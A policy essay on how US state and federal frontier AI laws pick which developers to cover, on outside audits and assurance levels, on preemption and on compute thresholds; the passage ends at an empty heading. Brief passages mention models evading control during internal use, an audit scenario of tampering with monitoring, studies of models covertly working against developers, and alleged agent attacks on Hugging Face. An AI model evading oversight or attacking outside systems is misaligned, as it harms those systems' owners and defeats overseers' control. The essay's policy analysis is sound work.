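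The $60 billion company would need a safety plan and an Illinois audit whether it had spent $400 million on a single model or $12 billion on a research programme. The federal bill would put it in the lowest class at the first spending level and the highest class at the second.

### The laboratory without revenue

The laboratory has spent three times the federal minimum for a large developer, but it owes no safety plan and no audit under either test. The Secretary of Commerce could still use the federal bill's emergency powers against it. But an emergency order depends on officials knowing about the emergency, and the laboratory would not have to send them the regular summaries of internal-use risks that a large developer sends.

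The exemption has some merit. A company that has no customers and keeps its model private has not given criminals access to it. Revenue is also easy to verify, and companies with revenue can usually pay for compliance.

None of that fits this laboratory very well. It has raised $3 billion, so it can afford an auditor. A thief could still steal its model's weights, an employee could sabotage its safety systems, and the model could evade control during internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan use these same dangers to justify regulating companies, and none of them requires a paying customer. Their argument supports a test on spending, but not a second test that exempts a developer for having no sales. The laboratory might even have many outside users and still no revenue, if it offered a popular chatbot for free.

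The exemption would end at different times under the two tests. Suppose the federal bill is already in force and the laboratory starts selling access to its model on March 1, 2028, taking in $60 million a month. On April 1 it would have more than $50 million in revenue and become large under the bill, and its plan would be due 90 days later, at the end of June. The states would not count its 2028 revenue of $600 million until January 1, 2029, so it could sell a frontier model for ten months before it was large in any state. At $40 million a month, it would take in $480 million in a full year and never become large under the states' test.

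Congress could close most of this gap by deleting the $50 million test. This probably wouldn't hurt any small business, because every company it would add to the large class has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years and trained a frontier model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample test has no revenue condition, but it would be less reliable here. It requires *more than* $1 billion in a single year, so a laboratory that spent $3 billion evenly over three years would fall just short, as would the start-up.

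A legislature that wanted to reduce the burden on companies without customers could require the safety plan in two stages. Spending alone could trigger the requirement to write the parts on security, internal use and incident response. The company could then be allowed to leave out the parts on release until it offered its model to the public.

### Universities, charities and foreign developers

A large research university may take in several billion dollars a year from tuition, hospitals and grants. If it trained a frontier model, it would count as large by the states' measure even if the project cost a small fraction of its budget, unless a statute exempted academic research. The federal bill's definitions contain no exemption for universities, but a university that spent $200 million would be far below the $1 billion threshold. If a cloud company donated the computing time, the university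 would not have "paid or incurred" that cost, so a spending test can miss a big project that relies on donated resources.

The federal bill doesn't define "gross revenues", so it is unclear whether it would cover a charity that had spent $1.5 billion in donations on AI research and sold nothing. The charity would be large if the term includes donations, and otherwise exempt. Removing the revenue test would settle this case too, because the charity's spending alone would make it large.

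A foreign company that publishes its models' weights is harder to regulate. The federal bill covers an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", and its revenue test is not limited to American sales, so a developer abroad that does business with Americans could qualify as large. But a company that gives its models away may earn so little from them that it falls below the revenue threshold, even with tens of millions of users worldwide, most of them running copies on computers it doesn't own. If it did qualify, an American court would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American offices or assets.

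If American officials could designate individual models, as the European Commission can, they could cover a widely used open-weight model whatever its developer earned or spent. They would still have to enforce the duties against a company overseas, and by then anyone who wanted the weights could already have downloaded them.

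## The case for requiring outside audits

Whether a law selects developers by compute, capability or spending, someone has to check that they comply. California and New York rely on what the companies publish and on officials who can sue if it proves false. Illinois will also send an auditor into the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case for outside audits. Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes them.

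### Why a company's word is not enough

Suppose a developer announces that its new model can't help a novice grow a pathogen. An outside researcher asks the public version for help, and it refuses. She can't tell whether the model is unable to help or a filter is blocking its answer. She also can't tell whether the developer ran five tests and published only the three with reassuring results. If the company keeps a more capable version for internal use, she can't test that one. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had no more access than ordinary users.

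The developer could publish more, but some of the evidence should stay private. A full account of a weapons test could help someone make the weapon, and a full description of a filter could help someone get around it. Training methods are also valuable to competitors and foreign governments.

Anthropic recently gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with its researchers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic then redacted much of the published version. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that this made METR's work harder for others to check, but he argued that revealing what drove the speedup would show competitors how to go faster too. As a result, the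 public learned something it couldn't have found out by itself but has to take part of the finding on trust.

Competition makes it risky to trust developers to check their own work. If one company spends three extra months on safeguards and a competitor skips the work but makes the same safety claims, customers who can't tell the difference have no reason to pay the careful company more. Staff who review a model's safety may also feel pressure to sign off in time for a launch, and a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts without anyone lying.

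Brundage and colleagues conclude that independent experts should examine the private evidence and publish their findings, much as financial auditors do with company accounts.

This shows that audits would be useful, but not that the law should require them. The paper's eight main recommendations include accrediting auditors and writing audits into government purchasing rules, but not a general legal duty to undergo an audit. The case for a mandate also depends on another point from Brundage and colleagues, that if audits are optional, responsible developers pay for them while the public remains exposed to the least careful ones. This is a strong reason to require audits, because companies with the most to hide are the most likely to decline them.

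Some of the people making the argument would benefit from a mandate. The paper's 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all evaluate models. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* lists the AI Underwriting Company, which employs another of the authors, among AVERI's funders. That doesn't make any of the premises false, but it is a reason to check the last one carefully, since it assumes that auditors can find what a company has missed or hidden.

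### What an audit should cover

An auditor can be right about the model she tested and still give a misleading picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error* and describe four ways it can happen. The auditor might test the flagship product but not the internal version, with fewer safeguards, that writes the company's code. The company might loosen a filter or give the model a new tool a week after the audit. Several components might each pass their tests but do harm when an AI agent uses them together. Or the public service might be well protected while the model's weights are stored on a poorly guarded server.

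Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its governance and its computing hardware. Checking the hardware can reveal undisclosed work. If a company has 100,000 chips but its records account for only 70,000, it may have used the rest to train a model that the auditor hasn't heard about. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the paper with Brundage, make a similar case for regulating companies rather than models.

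### The four AI Assurance Levels

An audit's reliability depends on what the auditor could see. Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) so that readers know how much to trust an audit. The last column of the table gives their January 2026 estimate of when each level would be feasible.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What could still be hidden | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
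| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, queried from outside with some filters switched off; the model's written reasoning; selected documents and staff statements | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of training logs; computing records; safety and incident documents; interviews across departments | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
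| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; detailed computing records; safety-related internal messages; authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware | Possibly early 2027, if major investment began soon |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware inspections; unannounced visits by several independently chosen teams | Entirely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027, on the same condition |

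A hypothetical developer has four problems. Its public model writes working attack code when testers ask in the usual ways. An executive approved the last release before the safety review was finished, and staff completed the paperwork afterwards. The company has also trained a large model without disclosing it, and engineers have falsified the computing records to hide it.

An AAL-1 auditor should find the attack code by running standard tests, but would probably accept the paperwork. An AAL-2 auditor has a good chance of finding the premature release by interviewing the people involved and comparing their accounts with the decision records. An AAL-3 auditor would normally spot the undisclosed training run in the computing records, but could miss it if the records were falsified well enough. AAL-4 is meant for this case, because its auditors would check the hardware itself rather than rely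 on the company's records.

Higher levels also require more independence from the auditor. At AAL-1, disclosing conflicts of interest is enough. AAL-2 adds waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, and requires auditors to have other sources of revenue. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which might, for example, include any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They don't assign the higher levels to anyone yet, because in January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. But they want companies to start pilots, since more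 dangerous models will call for more certainty. They think AAL-4 might eventually be needed to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

### Where the Illinois and federal checks would fall

The paper came out before Illinois passed its law and Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. The two checks' positions on the scale are therefore inferred from the legal texts, and Brundage and colleagues have not endorsed this placement.

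The Illinois audit probably falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2, but the law would allow a weaker one. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reviews internal controls, which resembles the organisational side of AAL-2. But the act sets no minimum duration and doesn't guarantee staff interviews or model testing, which even an AAL-1 audit includes. An auditor could arguably satisfy the act by reading documents for three weeks and assuming they were accurate.

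The independent verification organization (IVO) in the federal bill would probably operate at about AAL-2. It would need good evidence of what a model can do to weigh the model's benefits against its catastrophic risk. Its assessments would continue for as long as the developer was covered, as at AAL-3. But the developer would hire the IVO, which breaks the AAL-3 rule on payment, and the bill doesn't guarantee the unlimited access that AAL-3 requires. The Under Secretary's regulations could raise or lower the IVO's level.

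The levels measure how sure an auditor can be of a finding, regardless of what the audit checks. A developer with a worthless biology test could therefore pass even an AAL-4 compliance audit. Brundage and colleagues avoid this problem by having auditors compare a company with industry best practice as well as with its own policies. The Illinois act doesn't require the comparison with best practice.

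### Other ways to check on developers

**Published promises and whistleblowers.** A defender of the California approach could argue that employees already have the access that an auditor would have to negotiate. An engineer can see a colleague skip a safety review as it happens, while a yearly audit might miss it or find it months later. California protects such an engineer from retaliation, and because it bans materially false statements, officials can act on what she tells them without a new auditing profession.

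California has also shown that a state that doesn't require audits can still sue a developer. In November 2026 it sued OpenAI over what its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The best known was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. No court has tested those claims yet, and the suit came months after the attack.

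Whistleblowing works only if someone inside the company recognises the problem and risks their career to report it. The AI commentator thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders. Whether or not the firings were justified, they could make colleagues more cautious. Audits would still work better with whistleblowers, because an employee can tell an auditor where to look.

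Government testers don't depend on fees from the companies they test, and they can use classified intelligence about attackers. Brundage and colleagues say that British and American government institutes have already tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed. But they doubt that most governments could hire and keep enough specialists to do this at scale, and they worry about giving one institution so much power over AI. An administration could, for instance, go easy on a company it favoured.

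Governments may also keep their methods secret. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes an August White House meeting between officials and leading AI companies that was meant to end confusion about the rules for frontier models.

Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors conduct the audits and a public authority supervise them. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit set up after Enron and other accounting scandals to oversee the auditors of American companies. The federal bill, which would license IVOs, is closer to this model than the Illinois act, which does not license auditors.

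**Insurers and customers.** Audits can also spread without a law. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories to certify their products because buyers avoid goods that no trusted outsider has tested. An insurer might charge an AI developer $10 million a year without an audit and $6 million with one, so the developer would buy an audit if it cost less than $4 million. Brundage also hopes that corporate customers and investors will start asking for audits.

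Markets put the least pressure on developers to prevent the disasters that frontier AI laws address. An insurer whose liability stops at $200 million has little reason to care whether a catastrophe costs $1 billion or $100 billion, and some insurers exclude harm from AI altogether. Customers mostly want to know whether a product works, and may not ask about a model that the developer uses only internally. A laboratory with $3 billion of investors' money and no sales has no customers to satisfy.

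### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

The largest American developers have promised to accept outside checks voluntarily. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company committed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use;
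- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord contains no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies, and doesn't specify what an auditor must test. A company could satisfy it with an AAL-1 review of one model or something less.

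Earlier that month, Anthropic and OpenAI had gone further, promising to host embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. Anthropic began in October. Six METR employees now work in its offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

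OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

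OpenAI says the assessors will get some of the resources its researchers have, including source code and training data, and that this is only a first phase. But the terms are narrower than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can talk to and may withhold information on security, technical or intellectual-property grounds, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). It can also ask Apollo for redactions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Thezvi notes that none of the four projects will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which is the main job of an Illinois auditor.

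These arrangements are still the best evidence for the voluntary approach. They started more than a year before the Illinois audit duty takes effect, and METR's team at Anthropic may see more than an Illinois auditor could demand. But Anthropic and OpenAI made similar promises and then gave evaluators quite different access, and either company could narrow its terms next year. Under the Illinois mandate, a developer will not be free to withhold materials that its auditor reasonably needs.

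### Who supports a legal requirement

OpenAI has endorsed mandatory audits at both the state and federal levels. It backed Illinois SB 315, and in September 2026 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told lawmakers that the company supported the audit requirement in the FRONTIER Act. That was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI has not endorsed the rest of the FRONTIER Act.

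Anthropic's draft federal bill also gives independent evaluators a role. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, says the aim is to let the Commerce Department use an evaluator's assessment when asking a court to block a dangerous model. He says Anthropic will revise the draft to make clearer that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators. thezvi quotes these statements in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and argues that the draft is still too weak to justify overriding state law.

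Google, Meta and xAI committed to outside audits by signing the accord, but they didn't commit to supporting a law. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* reports that the text says only that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the commitments a "significant positive step" in a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Some people see the companies' support for audits as self-interest, since large developers can afford them most easily.

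A coalition that includes Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen asked Senate leaders on September 16 to make audits mandatory and independent. In their letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the signatories also insist that the government, not the companies, set the safety standards. OpenAI also wants mandatory national requirements, but it would have leading developers work together on industry standards, so the companies could end up helping to write the standards they are audited against.

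## The case that these duties protect the largest developers

Large developers that help write the standards for their own audits could make those standards hard for smaller rivals to meet. That worry is part of a wider objection that frontier AI laws protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. A company with $200 billion in revenue can easily pay for a compliance department, while a young competitor has to take the money out of research.

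People usually make this objection as a single complaint, but it contains five claims, and some could be true while others are false:

- Compliance costs a small company about as much as a big one, so it takes a larger share of the small company's budget.
- Fixed thresholds reach smaller companies as computing gets cheaper.
- Covered companies pass their duties on to customers and suppliers by contract.
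- The largest companies shape the standards and train the auditors.
- Every state that writes its own law adds to these costs.

### The same bill for companies of different sizes

A $2 million audit would cost 0.4% of yearly revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.001% for one that earns $200 billion. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, makes a version of this argument. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports his warning that inconsistent state rules could be especially costly for smaller businesses and lead some services to leave the states where compliance is hardest.

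The claim that these duties protect the largest developers is much more plausible when the competitor is mid-sized than when it is small. The usual reply is that the laws exempt small developers. None of the three states requires a safety plan from a company with $500 million in revenue or less, and Illinois doesn't make such a company pay for an audit. These exemptions protect start-ups, but they don't help a challenger that earns $600 million a year and competes with Google. That company needs the same kind of audit as Google, and probably has fewer lawyers and safety staff to prepare for it. How much this matters depends on what an audit costs.

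The federal bill would add another cost of this kind. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, large developers would pay registration fees that cover the cost of running the register. The bill doesn't specify how to divide that cost. If the register cost $2 million a year and ten companies split it equally, each would pay $200,000 regardless of size. A fee based on revenue would avoid this problem.

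### Thresholds that stay still while prices fall

Opponents of SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, argued that its threshold would become outdated. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), they feared that without a way to add other measures, the threshold might cover routine development and miss small models with worrying capabilities.

The first half of that fear has some basis, because the computing for a 10^26-operation training run might cost only about $17.5 million by the end of 2028 if prices keep falling at the rate Heim and Koessler cite. But the newer state laws have a revenue test that SB 1047 lacked, so a company that crosses the compute threshold has only the lighter duties until its revenue passes $500 million.

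Inflation slowly weakens that protection. If prices rise by 3% a year and no legislature adjusts the $500 million threshold, in ten years it will be worth about $372 million in today's money. Under the federal bill, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must consider inflation when reviewing the thresholds but doesn't have to raise them.

Raising the compute threshold also worsens the second problem critics fear, because it exempts more small companies from the law, including any that have learned to build a dangerous model cheaply. A legislature can better relieve small companies by raising the revenue and spending thresholds, because it can still require every frontier developer to report incidents.

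### Duties that arrive by contract

A law can affect start-ups that are exempt from it. For example, a company with thirty employees might prepare biology data for a large developer that is its main customer. Under the federal bill, an auditor would have to assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the safety plan among employees and contractors. The developer would therefore have a reason to make the start-up follow its security rules, keep records and accept inspections. The start-up could lose the developer's business if it refused, even though the bill would impose no duties on it.

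The size exemptions don't rebut this claim, because they only limit what a company owes the government. A better reply is that the laws don't prescribe any contract terms, and large companies often impose security rules on their suppliers anyway. Some of the extra terms might also be worth having. Even a firm with thirty employees should probably protect the pathogen data it handles. Measuring the added burden would require comparing supplier contracts from before and after California's law took effect in January 2026.

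The federal bill's emergency orders would pose a different risk to small companies that build on other people's models. An order suspending a model would, by default, also cover any model made by modifying its weights, including by fine-tuning. A start-up that fine-tuned the model through the developer's online service could suddenly lose its product even if it had done nothing wrong. A start-up that had downloaded published weights might be able to keep operating, because an order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them.

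The laws could also favour developers that keep their weights private. A company that publishes its weights gives up most of its control over how people use the model, so an auditor may find its plans for responding to an incident less reassuring. Under the federal bill, publishing weights could also count as a substantial modification and require a new transparency report. Supporters of open-weight models can fairly call this a disadvantage, but it would be unfair only if the extra scrutiny exceeded the extra risk.

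### Who writes the standards

Suppose the two biggest developers test for weapons risk with trials of 200 volunteers, and auditors come to treat trials of that size as normal. A smaller developer has a cheaper test that works just as well. It would have to persuade its auditor, who learned the job at one of the two big companies, that the cheaper test is enough, or pay for a trial it doesn't need.

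These duties could protect the largest developers. The federal bill would require safety plans to incorporate widely accepted industry practices, which the largest developers have had the most influence on. Illinois and the federal bill both require auditors to have experience working with frontier model safety experts, many of whom have worked for or with the largest developers.

People on both sides of the preemption debate see difficulties with audits. Schruers wants lawmakers to define what an audit measures and which standards it applies, and suggests drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who supports state AI laws, says lawmakers there are considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors.

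Under the federal bill, the independent verification organizations (IVOs) that assess very large developers would have to disclose their funding sources. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how independent IVOs were and on any barriers to new ones entering the market. IVOs could also subcontract part of an assessment to a specialist, which would give small evaluation firms a way in. But these rules don't apply to the auditors who would check large developers' compliance. As in Illinois, those auditors would mainly have to be competent and have no financial interest in the developer.

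Conflict-of-interest rules cannot increase the number of clients available to auditors. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten companies in the United States do the most advanced AI work. An auditor whose income comes equally from three of them loses a third of it if one leaves.

This is probably the most convincing of the five claims, because exempting small companies would not address it. But it is mainly a reason for a public authority to set the standards, and it is a reason to drop audits only if no authority can do that well. The federal bill would let the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for safety plans and IVO assessments. Small and large developers could both comment during that process, but large developers have more staff to do so.

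### Whether fifty states would mean fifty rulebooks

In June 2026, Erin Houchin, a Republican representative from Indiana, supported a draft federal law, warning against falling behind China "through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

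About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also concerns state AI laws in general, so it doesn't measure what frontier safety laws cost a small developer.

State laws can conflict in ways that a company can't resolve by following the stricter rule. Schruers gives the example of online safety rules that require a company to verify a user's age while restricting the personal information it could use to do so. The differences between the frontier laws are easier to manage. California generally allows 15 days to report a serious safety incident and Illinois allows 72 hours, so a developer that always reports within 72 hours meets both deadlines. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they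 are.

Similar laws still cause some duplication. A developer has to file with several agencies, and a large one that breaks the same promise in three states could face three lawsuits, with penalties of up to $1 million each for a first violation, or $3 million in total. The laws could also diverge. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety plans, including in bills from Michigan and Massachusetts, but states could still add other duties.

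Utah's HB 286, for example, would have required a company that already complied in California to write something new for Utah. The bill used the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law and the same 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, but it would also have given whistleblowers a right to sue. Large developers would have needed a separate child protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that children could foreseeably reach.

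HB 286 passed a House committee without dissent, but White House opposition helped stop it in the state Senate. In a February 12, 2026 letter, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs called the bill "unfixable". The passages quoted by Broadband Breakfast give no reason, so they don't show that the White House thinks such laws protect the largest developers. In its March 2026 legislative framework, the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which is closer to Houchin's argument. Fiefia, who wrote the bill, has since won a seat in the state Senate and plans to bring it back.

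### Why large developers support audits

OpenAI has backed audits in Illinois and in Congress. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, says large developers and safety advocates both support disclosure and third-party audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Critics see this support as a sign that audits favour big companies. At least three other explanations are possible, and they lead to different predictions.

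A company that wants to hold back its rivals should favor thresholds that cover them and oppose exemptions. OpenAI's positions partly fit this pattern. The Illinois law it endorsed exempts every company with $500 million in revenue or less. But the audit requirement it supports in the FRONTIER Act would cover a challenger with $200 million in yearly revenue and $1.5 billion in AI spending over three years. No state requires such a company to have an audit.

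Perhaps audits just cost these companies little, since they already write safety plans and hire outside testers. If so, we would expect them to support duties that resemble their current practice and resist those that go further. OpenAI's actions fit this explanation well. It has endorsed the federal audit requirement but not the rest of the bill, which includes emergency orders and assessments of whether safeguards are good enough. It has also kept the right to withhold information from its voluntary assessors.

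A company that mainly wants one national rule should lose interest in a federal law that leaves stronger state laws in place. OpenAI's support for the Illinois law is some evidence against that motive, because the law added a duty that California and New York didn't have. However, a company might also support matching state laws as a step towards a national one. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported a June 2026 draft that would have suspended state laws for three years. Their reaction to a version without that suspension would help show whether a single national rule is their main aim.

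Finally, the companies may be worried about the danger. If so, we should expect them to accept limits even when competitors don't face them. Anthropic and OpenAI have let in outside evaluators without being legally required to, which is consistent with that worry but also improves their reputations at a time of public alarm. Supporting binding adequacy assessments that could delay their own releases would be stronger evidence.

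So far, low added cost seems to best explain why a large developer would support these duties, but a company can have several motives, and its executives may disagree with each other. Motives are also weak evidence of a law's effects, since a company could support a good law for selfish reasons or sincerely support one that happened to hurt its competitors.

### Three versions of preemption

Since early June, Congress has had three proposals for dealing with state frontier laws. They would affect small developers in different ways.

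Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4. It would have stopped states from enforcing laws, including existing ones, that specifically regulate the development of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that "development" meant what a developer does before deployment, and that the ban would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it. The federal duties on safety plans, reports and audits would have ended then too. States could still have regulated how people use AI and kept their general laws.

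This freeze would have helped many developers that frontier laws don't cover. Trahan's office said the freeze would reach California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data and isn't limited to frontier models. The draft would also have exempted the smallest frontier developers from even the basic duties. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it excluded any company with gross revenue of $50 million or less.

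Many state officials objected to losing their powers. In a June 16 letter, 203 lawmakers from 42 states opposed the freeze and predicted that technology companies would use it to get state measures struck down in court. Fiefia, who signed the letter, says three years is "a lifetime in AI". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that Congress can displace state laws at once, but reliable evaluation methods and certified assessors will take years to develop, so for a while there might be no working rules at either level.

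Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, is narrower. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the areas of transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate the companies that deploy AI, and set rules for their own purchases. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives no expiry date for the ban.

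"New" obligations could mean those that a state creates after the federal law passes, in which case California's SB 53 would survive, or those that go beyond the federal ones. The sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, which favours the second reading, but a court might give more weight to the ordinary meaning of "new".

A small frontier developer could be worse off under this version of the bill than under state law. Unlike the June draft, it sets no minimum revenue for the basic duties. The developer would have one set of rules, but it would risk fines of up to $1 million a day that it does not now face in California or Illinois.

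On November 19, Trahan released a section-by-section outline of a rewrite with "floor preemption", meaning the federal law would override weaker state laws, while those that protect the public more would remain in force. She had not published the full text by November 29. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that she may go ahead without Obernolte.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which law is "more protective". The Illinois audit covers more of a developer's legal duties than the July bill's audit, but the July bill gives auditors a clearer right to interview staff and inspect systems. If the rewrite keeps those terms, a court would have to pick one law if it compared them as a whole, but might keep the stronger parts of both if it compared them clause by clause. The developer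 would then have to meet a combination of requirements that no legislature wrote.

The table applies the three versions to a company that has trained a frontier model and has earned $30 million in total.

| Version | Existing state frontier laws | The company's federal duties | What a state could add later |
|---|---|---|---|
| June draft | Suspended for three years | None | Nothing aimed at model development during the freeze |
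| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Displaced, if courts follow the sponsors' summary | Transparency reports and incident reports | No new duties on risk transparency, audits or incident reporting |
| November outline | Stronger laws survive | Depends on the unpublished text | Anything more protective than the federal law |

For this company, the main risk under the November outline is a future state law with lower thresholds. A state could require a safety plan from every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, and the law would probably survive because it was more protective. The July bill would block such a law. It might also stop a state from imposing these duties on a developer below 10^26 operations whose model turned out to be dangerous, since the ban refers to "AI developers" in general.

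Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, suggests a way to get consistency without a broad ban. Congress would match the strongest protections in state law, and courts would settle any direct conflicts in the usual way. A developer that met the federal standard would have little left to do in any state. This would help small developers only if Congress also kept the states' exemptions. A law that combined the strictest duty from each state with the lowest threshold would be harder on them than any law they face now.

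This is unlikely to be settled soon. In September, Obernolte hoped for a floor vote in December. At the December 1 panel where Schruers spoke, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Butler did not expect a bill to be signed by then.

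## How well compute and capability tests identify dangerous models

A coverage test can miss a dangerous model or cover a harmless one. A lower threshold misses fewer dangerous models but covers more harmless ones, so the best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

A compute threshold that covers some harmless models does little harm if their developers only have to file a report. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute thresholds on this ground, arguing that registration has little downside and gives the government a much better view of who is training what. The same threshold would be far too crude for deciding which models to ban.

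### Hooker's case against counting operations

Hooker (2024) made the first full case against these thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calling them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She headed Cohere For AI, the research lab of the AI developer Cohere, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* summarises her evidence for policymakers. Cohere has a commercial interest in where governments set thresholds, but much of the evidence concerns public models, so others can check it.

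Hooker gives many examples of small models that beat large ones. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best scores among those with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

These examples show that parameters are a poor guide to ability, but the laws' thresholds are based on training operations. By the usual approximation, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10^23 operations, while a 176-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens takes 5.3 × 10^23. The first model would therefore rank as larger under a compute threshold. The leaderboard also left out the leading companies' closed models, so it couldn't show whether small models were catching up with the frontier.

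Hooker makes a stronger case about improvements that add few or no training operations. A developer can connect a finished model to a search engine, let it use software tools, or give it a whole book to consult before it answers. Hooker cites estimates, as do Heim and Koessler, that such improvements can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations would perform like one trained with 10^26.

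The biology threshold in President Biden's executive order, set at 10^23 operations, could cover low-risk models and miss dangerous ones. The protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it by a factor of six, but Hooker writes that models around this size don't appear clearly riskier than earlier ones. The threshold also applied only to models trained mainly on biological sequences, so a developer could avoid it by keeping that data below half the total. Galactica-120B, for example, had some biological abilities but probably wouldn't have counted as a biology model.

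She also doubts that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. If so, there is no scientific reason to choose 10^26 over a number three times higher or lower. Heim and Koessler agree that the right level is highly uncertain, but they say her essay lacks nuance about the purpose of a threshold, which in their design only selects models for a closer look.

Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically to cover a set percentile of each year's models, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. A percentile would keep the number of covered models manageable. However, it would cover the same share of models every year regardless of how many were dangerous, so it could include harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

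### How fast the required compute falls

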